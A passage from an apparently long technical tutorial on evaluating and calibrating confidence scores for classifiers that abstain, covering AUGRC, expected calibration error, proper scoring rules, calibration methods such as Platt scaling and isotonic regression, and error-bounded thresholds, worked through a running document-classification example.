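AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) equals the average rate of undetected mistakes over all levels of coverage, here 0.062 for the five-band score and 0.060 for the two-value score. A mistake's weight in AUGRC rises only in proportion to its rank. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

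AUGRC is easier to interpret as a general benchmark, but AURC gives the most weight to the mistakes that matter for a system that answers only its most confident 10% of cases. Any average over all thresholds includes many that the operators will never use. Traub and colleagues recommend an average for developing methods and the error at a fixed threshold for judging an application.

An operator with an error limit can report coverage at that limit, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does. With at most 10% error and no random choice among ties, the five-band score covers 60% of the documents and the two-value score covers 80%. If only a range of coverage is known in advance, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) takes the area under the curve up to a chosen coverage and divides it by that coverage. It also keeps the classifier fixed when comparing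 scores, since a more accurate classifier would lower the curve even with a worse score.

Even a good ranking may not improve the final result. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, separately examines whether the next step corrects the doubtful cases that the system has picked out. If the clerks misread blurred scans as often as the classifier does, sending them those scans does little to reduce errors.

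### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The five bands of the document example give the points (0.97, 0.95), (0.90, 0.85), (0.80, 0.70), (0.65, 0.50) and (0.45, 0.30). All five lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident in every band, and the gap grows from 0.02 in the highest band to 0.15 in the lowest. The diagram should also show the number of cases behind each point, because a point based on ten cases may be far from the diagonal by chance.

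**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases. With scores grouped into bins, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in the bin and n the total. With one bin per band:

| Band | Share of cases | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 |
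| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0150 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 |
| ECE | | | **0.0705** |

On average, the score differs from the share of right answers by about 7 percentage points. ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or at which scores the error occurs.

### How bins and sample size change the figure

Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them. Suppose the operators notice that the scores are 0.07 too high on average and subtract 0.07 from each. The new scores are 0.90, 0.83, 0.73, 0.58 and 0.38, which are too low in bands A and B and too high in the rest. ECE for these scores is 0.0485 with one bin per band, 0.0155 with two bins divided at 0.5, and 0.0005 with a single bin. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that, apart from sampling noise, binning can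 only make ECE look smaller than it is.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect and raises the measured ECE. A perfectly calibrated score, with values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 for the five bands, has a true ECE of 0. In a test on 1,000 new documents, its measured ECE would average about 0.021, because the share of right answers in each band would differ a little from the score by chance. With 100 documents the average would be about 0.064, almost as high as the true ECE of the raw scores. With 1,000 documents, dividing each band into four narrower bins would roughly double the average, to about 0.041.

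The number of bins therefore has to suit the number of cases. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) balances the two effects by letting the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size, which suggests roughly 10 bins for 1,000 cases. The position of the bins also matters, because some bins of equal width may be almost empty. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) contrasts equal-width bins with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from the same kind of bins and similar numbers of cases.

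When scores can take any value, no choice of bins fully solves the problem. Each exact score may occur only once, and one right or wrong answer is almost no evidence of the share of right answers at that score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a theorem about this for the squared version of ECE. If a score can take every value in some interval around c, every estimator has an average error of at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution, however large the sample. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5. The theorem doesn't apply to the document scores, because they have only five values.

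Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a measure without bins. It sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, the products average out to zero. If the scores are too high throughout a region, neighbouring differences there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls far below that error only when calibration varies erratically from one score to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a recalibration function fitted on separate data. Its estimate of ordinary ECE is unbiased as long as this function correctly identifies which scores are too high and which are too low, even if it misjudges by how much.

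### The Brier score and log loss

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. **Log loss** is the average of −ln(q), where q is the score for a right answer and one minus the score for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

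Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. They don't need bins, but each combines calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones in one number, as three sets of scores for the document example show.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0705 | 0.817 | 0.142 | 0.441 |
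| Calibrated by band | 0 | 0.817 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| 0.76 for every document | 0 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.551 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score and log loss, because it doesn't distinguish between documents. The raw scores have a Brier score of 0.1423, of which 0.0078 is due to miscalibration and 0.1345 would remain after recalibration. Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell which part to work on. Traub and colleagues object to evaluating abstention with the Brier score or log loss for this reason, and because neither applies to a score that isn't a probability.

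Log loss grows without limit as the score of a wrong answer approaches 1. At exactly 1 the loss is infinite, so *ShiftGuard* keeps probabilities at or above 10⁻¹⁵. Even with this floor, one wrong answer with a score of 1 among 1,000 cases would add about 0.035 to the average loss.

A risk-coverage curve that counts mistakes has the opposite weakness, because it can't detect wrong probabilities that still rank predictions correctly. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shadows in overhead images, measured how much a model deteriorates in new places by computing the area under the curve in two ways. The deterioration was 0.136 when the curve counted wrong pixels and 0.315 when it used log loss. According to the paper, counting only mistakes misses more than half of the calibration failure.

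### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, start from the observation that most decisions depend on whether a probability passes a threshold. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether it exceeds 80%. They therefore measure calibration over intervals of scores. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s(X) be the score. **Cutoff Calibration Error** is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

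|E[(Y − s(X)) × 1{s(X) ∈ I}]|.

The last factor is 1 for cases whose score lies in the interval and 0 for the rest. For each interval, the operators add up outcome minus score over the documents in it, divide by the total number of documents, and take the absolute value. They then look for the interval with the largest result. The answered cases are those with scores in one of these intervals, from the threshold to 1.

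The raw scores are overconfident in every band, so the largest total comes from the whole range and equals the ECE, 0.0705. With the scores shifted down by 0.07, the errors total 0.024 in one direction across bands A and B, and 0.0245 in the other across bands C to E. Cutoff Calibration Error is then 0.0245, about half the ECE of 0.0485. This measure can never exceed ECE, but it also searches narrower intervals, so the errors don't cancel out as they did in a single wide bin.

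Rossellini and colleagues call a measure **testable** if a finite sample can estimate it reliably, whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that the estimate from n cases lies within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound shrinks as n grows, which no estimate of ECE can guarantee for scores that vary continuously. It is far too loose for planning a test, however. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence it is 0.71, and reaching 0.05 would take about 200,000 cases.

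They call a measure **actionable** if a small value guarantees good decisions. Suppose a system compares its score directly with a threshold calculated from costs. They prove that, with losses scaled so that a wrong answer costs 1, the system's expected loss exceeds that of the best monotone recalibration by at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. In the document example with W = 10, the excess is therefore at most 2 × 10 × 0.0705 = 1.41 per document. The actual excess at a threshold of 0.8 was 0.15.

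Distance from Calibration measures how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. It is testable but fails the second requirement. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a system is right 75% of the time and scores its right answers just under 0.75 and its wrong answers just over 0.75. These scores are almost identical to a constant 0.75, which is calibrated, so the distance is tiny. But at a threshold of 0.75, the system gives every wrong answer and withholds every right one.

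The guarantee for Cutoff Calibration Error covers only monotone recalibration, which never reverses the order of two cases. Rossellini and colleagues defend this limit as common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but leave it at home when the chance is higher. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this limit leaves out other kinds of miscalibration. In their experiments, Cutoff Calibration Error stopped tracking the loss from bad decisions when the best correction wasn't monotone.

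They also prove that no measure can be testable and still guarantee good decisions of every kind for people who treat the exact score as the true probability. Their measure, SCDL, avoids this by having the user round the score before acting on it. The objection matters less for abstention than for decisions with many options. In a result that Bairaktari and colleagues cite, the regret from replacing one action with another is at most a multiple of Cutoff Calibration Error. That multiple grows with the number of actions, and a system that answers or abstains has only two.

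Rossellini and colleagues prove that with isotonic regression, a common calibration method, Cutoff Calibration Error approaches zero as the number of labelled cases grows, whatever the distribution. Platt scaling, another common method, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores and has no such guarantee. They construct a case where it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve fits the true relation between scores and outcomes. This case doesn't show that Platt scaling usually fails. The paper also describes a modified version of Platt scaling with the same guarantee as isotonic regression.

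### Failures that an overall figure hides

ECE is an average, so it can be low even when the one error that affects the decision to answer or abstain remains. Suppose the operators recalibrate every band except C. ECE falls from 0.0705 to 0.015, but with a threshold of 0.8 the classifier still answers band C, and the total cost stays at 1,450, the same as with the raw scores.

A low Cutoff Calibration Error can also hide a large gap between the average score and the share of right answers within a small interval. If the error is δ, that gap can be as large as δ divided by the share of cases in the interval. For example, an error of 0.02 allows a gap of 0.02 among all cases but 0.4 among the 5% of cases closest to the threshold. Operators should therefore check the gap in a narrow range on each side of the threshold.

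They should also compare the average score with accuracy among answered cases. At a raw threshold of 0.90, the average score of the answered documents is 0.947, but only 91.7% of the answers are right. This 3-point gap is less than half the overall ECE, but it accounts for the 18 mistakes beyond the number predicted from the raw scores in the earlier calculation.

Subgroups can be miscalibrated in opposite directions, as the typed documents and blurred scans in band B were (the grouping loss described above). Their errors cancel in the band's average, so ECE doesn't detect them. A separate reliability diagram for each type of document would show these errors, if someone has recorded the type.

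Calibration error is worth measuring separately for rare classes, because they contribute little to an average. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined 25 clinical conditions and found most of the miscalibration among patients who had the condition, the rarer class. Conditions with higher calibration error in that class also had worse results when the system rejected its least confident predictions. The paper treats high calibration error in any minority class as an early warning that abstention won't help much. The evidence is a correlation across conditions and training runs, so it doesn't show that recalibrating the class would make abstention more useful.

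A small subgroup can also look miscalibrated by chance. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, ECE was between 3 and 10 percentage points on every dataset and subset except a Bosnian one, where it was 36.5 points. That subset had only 15 cases, and the paper draws no conclusion from it. Even a perfectly calibrated score of about 0.7 would have an average ECE of about 21 points on 15 cases spread evenly over five bins. Checking many subgroups makes a false finding more likely, since about one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance.

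### How many labelled cases to use

An error rate from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of answers tested. With the threshold at 0.90, the document classifier made 50 mistakes in 600 answers, or 8.3%. The standard error is √(0.083 × 0.917 / 600) = 0.0113. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.1% to 10.5%. Because the interval includes 10%, this test doesn't establish that the true rate is below 10%.

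To reach a margin of h on either side, the operators need about

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h²

cases, where p is the share they expect to find.

| Expected share of wrong answers | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 8.3% | 326 | 734 | 2,934 |
| 30% | 896 | 2,017 | 8,067 |

The required sample size counts only cases in the group whose error rate the operators want to know. To measure the error rate among answered cases to within 1 percentage point, they need about 2,900 answered documents. At 60% coverage, that means labelling about 4,900 documents, unless they label only those above the threshold. Each subgroup needs its own sample of this size, and so does a narrow range of scores near the threshold. The sample-size formula is unreliable when the expected number of mistakes is small, and an exact binomial or Wilson interval is safer in that case.

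A decision may need a less precise estimate than a published error rate does. In band C, 105 of 150 answers were right, so the 95% interval for the share of right answers is about 63% to 77%. The interval is wide, but all of it lies below a threshold of 0.8, so 150 cases are enough to show that the classifier should abstain in this band at that threshold. All of these intervals are valid only if the test cases resemble the cases seen in use and the operators fixed the threshold before they looked at the labels.

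## Turning raw scores into probabilities

When operators calculate a threshold from costs and the reliability diagram shows that the scores are too high or too low, they need a calibration map, a function that turns each raw score into an estimated probability. They leave the classifier unchanged, run it on a calibration set, and record each case's score and whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). They then fit the map to these pairs and apply it to every new score. The calibration set should exclude training cases because a classifier is usually right more often on cases it has already seen, so a map fitted to them would give probabilities that are too high.

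### Platt scaling

John Platt introduced this method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw scores aren't probabilities. It passes a score z through an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The number *a* stretches or compresses the scale, and *b* shifts it. The operators choose the pair that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. With only two numbers to fit, a few hundred labelled cases can be enough.

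If the raw score s lies between 0 and 1, the operators can first convert it to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). In the document example, band C's score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386. The best fit to all 1,000 documents is about a = 1.045 and b = −0.623, which gives band C a probability of 0.695. Its true share of right answers is 0.70, and the probabilities for the other four bands are also within one percentage point of their true shares.

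Some software applies the curve to the score itself, without first converting it to log-odds. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, tests both versions and describes the log-odds as the more natural input. Without the conversion, the best curve for the documents gives band C a probability of 0.77. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier would then answer in band C, where it is right only 70% of the time.

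Platt scaling can also go wrong when the calibration set is very small. If every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, the best-fitting curve becomes infinitely steep. To prevent this, Platt replaced the target values 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With eight right answers and two wrong ones, the targets are 0.9 and 0.25.

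### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs, or logits, by a positive constant T, called the temperature. For example, a two-class network with a logit of 3 in favour of its answer has a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−3) = 0.953. Dividing by T = 2 reduces the logit to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.818. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence towards an even split between the classes, and one below 1 raises it. Accuracy is unaffected because the predicted class stays the same.

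Operators usually pick the temperature with the lowest log loss on labelled cases, as *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) describes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead uses the temperature with the lowest ECE, so the result depends on the choice of bins. The textbook reproduces figures from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, in which temperature scaling cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network and from 4.9% to 2.0% for LeNet 5, a much smaller and older network.

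Operators who can't see the logits can use the logarithms of the class probabilities instead. For any one case, these differ from the logits only by a constant, which softmax cancels. Berta and colleagues also tested two more flexible variants of temperature scaling and never found log-probabilities significantly worse than logits.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of error. Suppose the operators divide the log-odds of the document scores by a temperature. The best value is about 1.28, which lowers the four highest scores but raises band E from 0.45 to 0.46, although only 30% of its answers are right. Band D falls only from 0.65 to 0.62, so at the threshold of 0.6 that follows from an abstention cost of 4, the classifier would still answer it, at a total cost of 2,100 instead of 1,950. Platt scaling avoids this because its intercept b can shift all the scores down.

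### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into intervals, called bins, and replaces every score in a bin with the share of correct answers there. The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. The method works whatever the shape of the relation between score and accuracy, but it needs enough labelled cases in every bin. With 100 cases in a bin and 80% of the answers correct, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

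Wide bins discard information. With ten equal-width bins, document bands A (0.97) and B (0.90) fall into the same bin and both get a probability of 550 / 600 = 0.917. No document then gets a probability above 0.917, so at a threshold of 0.95 the classifier would never answer, although band A is right 95% of the time. Narrow bins can hold so few cases that one may by chance get a lower value than the bin below it.

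### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins, on the condition that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all maps that meet this condition, it finds the one with the smallest total squared difference from the outcomes. The standard procedure is:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each outcome as a block of its own.
2. If a block has a lower average than the block before it, merge the two and give every case in them the joint average.
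3. Repeat until the averages never fall.

Suppose five cases, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third outcome is lower than the second, so the procedure merges these two into a block with an average of 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

The share of right answers already rises from band E to band A, so isotonic regression merges no bands and gives each one its own share: 0.30 for E, 0.50 for D, 0.70 for C, 0.85 for B and 0.95 for A.

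A smaller calibration set could easily give a different map. Suppose the operators label only 100 documents, and the classifier gets 15 of 20 right in band B and 12 of 15 in band C. The shares, 75% and 80%, are in the wrong order, so both bands get 27 / 35 = 0.77. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would then abstain on band B as well, raising the cost of 1,000 documents from 1,300 to 1,400. Band C would look better than band B about 13% of the time with samples of this size, but hardly ever with 1,000 labeled documents.

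The five-case example also shows that isotonic regression tends to produce extreme probabilities. It gave a probability of exactly 1 based on two correct answers. If the answer in a later case with that score is wrong, the log loss is infinite.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case. The operators add the case to the calibration set as if its answer were wrong, fit the map and read off the probability p₀. They then do the same as if the answer were right, which gives p₁. If they need a single probability, the usual formula is

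p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose a new case scores between the third and fourth of the five cases above. If its answer is wrong, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and isotonic regression gives the new case 1/3. If its answer is right, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the new case gets 1. The two values combine into a single probability of 1 / (1 − 1/3 + 1) = 0.6. The wide interval, from 0.33 to 1, shows that five cases are too few.

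Document band B has 170 right answers out of 200, so the two values are 170 / 201 = 0.846 and 171 / 201 = 0.851, and the formula gives 171 / 202 = 0.847. For any band with k right answers out of n, the formula gives (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is never exactly 0 or 1.

If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the value that assumed the true outcome is perfectly calibrated. But the interval isn't a confidence interval for the share of right answers. In band B, the interval is half a percentage point wide, while the 95% margin of error for that share is about 5 points on either side.

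### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method gives for the same 1,000 documents.

| Band | Raw score | Share right | Platt (log-odds) | Temperature | Histogram (ten equal-width bins) | Isotonic | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.95 | 0.948 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.85 | 0.847 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.747 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.697 |
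| D | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.304 |

Isotonic regression looks perfect because the table compares it with the outcomes it was fitted to. New cases give a fairer comparison. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested calibration methods with 21 classifiers on two-class problems with tabular data. They used 30 datasets of about 500 to 50,000 cases, according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), which draws on the same research. One of the methods, beta calibration, adds a third number to Platt scaling so that the curve can bend differently at high and low scores.

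| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of runs with lower log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised the average log loss. A likely reason is that it gave some cases probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Venn–Abers prediction had fewer severe failures, but it more than doubled the processor time for new cases.

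Calibration often made the strongest classifiers worse. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, generally had a lower log loss without it. Part of the decline may come from the experiment's design. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the calibrated classifiers learned from fewer examples than the uncalibrated ones.

Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, using stored predictions from existing classifiers. Smooth maps beat binning methods. General-purpose learning methods, such as boosted decision trees that predict the outcome from the score, weren't competitive unless adapted for calibration.

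With many classes, the best method depends on which probabilities the operators need. To decide when to abstain, they usually need only the probability that the chosen answer is right. They can estimate it by labeling each past answer right or wrong and fitting a two-class map to the top score. The other classes' probabilities may still be wrong, which matters if the system must weigh a likely diagnosis against a rare but dangerous one.

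A simple way to calibrate every class is to fit a separate map for each class against all others, then rescale the results to add up to 1. With 1,000 classes and 10,000 labelled cases, each map would have only about ten examples of its own class. Berta and colleagues found that problems with many classes need methods designed for all classes together. Temperature scaling is the simplest of these. Vector scaling scales and shifts each class's logit separately, which takes 2,000 parameters for 1,000 classes. Matrix scaling also lets each class's logit affect the others and needs about a million parameters, so it overfits easily unless the fitting procedure penalises large adjustments.

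### What calibration does to the ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope a is strictly increasing, so it preserves the ranking. Histogram binning and isotonic regression create ties, but operators can break them using the raw score. Centred isotonic regression, a variant that joins the middles of the steps with sloping lines, removes many ties.

The flat steps have a statistical advantage, however. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee that ECE shrinks to zero for every distribution only if its outputs concentrate on relatively few values. An operator who wants that guarantee must therefore give up some detail in the ranking.

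Temperature scaling can reorder cases, as an earlier example showed, but only with three or more classes. Two cases with the same top logit show why:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| (2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.752 | 0.552 |

The upper case has one strong rival class, and the lower case has two weaker ones. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of weak rivals proportionally more than those of strong ones, so confidence falls more in the lower case. The two cases swap places in the confidence ranking at a temperature of about 1.15 and stay swapped at every higher temperature.

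### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot ask how much of a classifier's remaining error better confidence scores could remove. They compare its accuracy at each level of coverage with that of a perfect ordering. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c at higher coverage. The gap between the two accuracies is at most the sum of the three parts named earlier: label noise, the classifier's distance from the best possible one, and ranking error, which occurs when the classifier answers cases it is less likely to get right than some it refuses. For a gap measured on a test sample, they add statistical noise, from the limited number of cases, and practical errors, from imperfect training or from new cases that differ from the training data. With these added, the limit holds unless the sample is very unrepresentative.

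Suppose the document classifier answers band A and a random half of band B, for 50% coverage. Its expected accuracy is 93.0%, while a perfect ordering would reach 100%. Band B again consists of 100 typed documents, with 97% right, and 100 blurred scans, with 73% right. If the classifier answered band A and the typed documents instead, its accuracy would be (380 + 97) / 500 = 95.4%. Ranking error therefore accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the 7-point gap. Closing the other 4.6 points would take a better classifier or clearer documents.

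In the CIFAR-100 experiment mentioned earlier, Rabanser and Papernot compared four confidence scores: the softmax response, the same score after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and a deep ensemble (the average of five networks). Self-adaptive training changes the labels of uncertain examples during training and adds a class for abstention. The table gives the full results from Rabanser's thesis, averaged over five runs. The gap is the area between the classifier's accuracy curve and the perfect curve. Lower is better for both measures.

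| Score | Small network: ECE | Gap | ResNet-18: ECE | Gap | WideResNet-50: ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

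The contrast is clearest for the small network. Temperature scaling removed about 94% of its calibration error but only about 1% of the gap, while the ensemble cut the gap by about a quarter. Some of that improvement may not come from better ranking, because an ensemble also changes the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods applied during training can affect accuracy and ranking together. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as a single network.

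Other researchers have reported larger effects of calibration on abstention, both good and bad. Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can harm it (both cited by Rabanser and Papernot). Galil and colleagues studied 523 classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes to CIFAR-100's 100, so temperature scaling has more scope to change how inputs rank by confidence.

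Rabanser and Papernot say the effect depends on the type of calibration. Temperature scaling can improve the ranking slightly, while some other methods damage it. In their appendix, they argue that temperature scaling rarely reorders cases because two cases change places only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because once two cases have changed places, they can stay reversed over a wide range of temperatures, as in the example above. The nearly unchanged gaps in the table are better evidence that the effect is small, at least for these networks.

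They advise against using histogram binning, vector scaling or Dirichlet calibration (a form of matrix scaling) for abstention, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods consistently lowered AUROC. Rabanser's thesis had listed vector and Dirichlet scaling among the ways to improve the ranking. The advice is compatible with the *CalArena* results, because Berta and colleagues judged the probabilities for all classes, not the order of the top scores. An operator who uses one of these methods should compare AUROC before and after calibration, and can keep using the raw score to decide which cases to answer.

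### Calibrating across subgroups

A single map can't separate the typed documents from the blurred scans in band B. **Multicalibration**, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the scores to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot measure the failure to meet this requirement as the largest value of

|E[(Y − s(X)) × c(X)]|

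over a chosen collection of weighting functions c, each with values between −1 and 1. A function that is 1 for scans and 0 for everything else picks out the scans. If the calibrated scores are right for scans in all other bands, the classifier gets 73 of the 100 scans in band B right where the scores predict 85, an error of 12 / 1,000 = 0.012.

To reduce the error, the operators can find the subgroup with the largest error, correct its scores, and repeat until every remaining error is below a limit. Here they would lower the scores of the scans in band B to 0.73 and raise those of the typed documents to 0.97. Unlike a map that uses the score alone, this correction changes the ranking. It moves the typed documents above band A, which gives the 95.4% accuracy at 50% coverage calculated earlier. The method works only for groups that the operators can recognise when a case arrives, and each group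 needs enough labelled cases.

Often nobody knows which groups matter. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to predicting a classifier's mistakes. If a second model predicts those mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier is miscalibrated in some group that the second model can recognise.

They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images, then using the other 20% to train a small network to predict its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the small network was little better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it increasingly outperformed both the softmax response and the temperature-scaled score as training went on, but not self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a set of car photographs, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. Operators can run the same test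 before they work on a better score.

Rabanser and Papernot also use the second model's advantage to derive a limit on the ranking error. Their proof drops a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage, so it doesn't establish the limit as stated. The missing factor is largest when a system answers few cases.

### Rejecting cases whose probabilities can't be trusted

A probability can be useful even when it is far from 0 or 1. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, so an ordinary refusal rule may accept it, but the doctor needs to know the 30% risk. The paper therefore proposes abstaining when the probability is unreliable rather than when the outcome is uncertain.

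Let f(X) be the predicted probability of cancer, Y the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and g(X) a selector that is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones. The system is **selectively calibrated** if

E[Y | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1] = α

for every probability α that it reports. Among accepted patients with a reported risk of 30%, 30% should develop cancer.

Suppose the document classifier's band C contains 100 documents from a familiar supplier, with 80 right answers, and 50 from a new supplier, with 25 right. The raw score of 0.80 is accurate for the familiar supplier but much too high for the new one. A selector that rejects the new supplier's documents makes the remaining scores in band C accurate. It would also keep any group of documents with an accurate score of 0.50, although Chow's rule might abstain on all of them. Selective calibration alone therefore doesn't keep the error rate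 low, so operators who also have to limit wrong answers still need a threshold on the accepted probabilities.

Fisch and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a separate network as the selector. Its training penalises calibration error among accepted cases and requires a minimum coverage, such as 80%, so that it can't succeed by rejecting nearly everything. To prepare it for unfamiliar data, they train it on data altered in various ways. They tested the method on image classification and lung-cancer risk, with kinds of alteration not used in training. It reduced calibration error, averaged over levels of coverage, by 18% to 25% compared with selection by ordinary confidence. They don't guarantee the same benefit for every change in the data.

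Later researchers trained the selector and the calibration map together. A map with few parameters often can't fit all the data, so the selector rejects a fixed share of cases and the map needs to fit only the rest. In tests on medical images and on classifying images into classes without training examples, the combined method gave lower calibration error than selection or recalibration alone.

### Choosing a method

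The choice depends mainly on how many labelled cases the operators have and whether they need a probability for every class. The limits in this table are rules of thumb.

| Labelled cases | Only the chance that the answer is right | A probability for every class |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Platt scaling on the log-odds | Temperature scaling |
| 200 to 1,000 | Platt scaling or beta calibration | Temperature scaling |
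| More than 1,000 | Venn–Abers or isotonic regression, compared with beta calibration | Up to about ten classes: matrix scaling with a penalty on large adjustments. Hundreds of classes: temperature scaling, or vector scaling with such a penalty |

Isotonic regression needs more data than a logistic curve because it estimates the whole shape of the map from scores to probabilities. Its error typically shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. If a logistic curve has the right shape, its error shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as many. The table omits histogram binning because isotonic regression chooses its own bins and keeps their probabilities in order.

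The operators should compare the calibrated scores with the raw ones on new labelled cases, using log loss or the total cost at their threshold. If calibration doesn't help, they should keep the raw scores, as Manokhin and Grønhaug's results suggest for some strong classifiers.

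## Setting a threshold with a known error rate from an uncalibrated score

Operators who need only one fixed threshold can leave the scores uncalibrated and count the errors among labelled cases that score at or above it. From that count, they can calculate a statistical bound on how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The bound is valid even if the score ranks cases poorly, but the system then has to abstain more often to meet the same error limit.

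### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose the operators settle on a threshold of 0.97 before they look at any labels. The document classifier then answers the 400 documents in band A and gets 20 wrong, or 5.0%. If the documents are independent of each other, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate b at which 20 or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only 5%:

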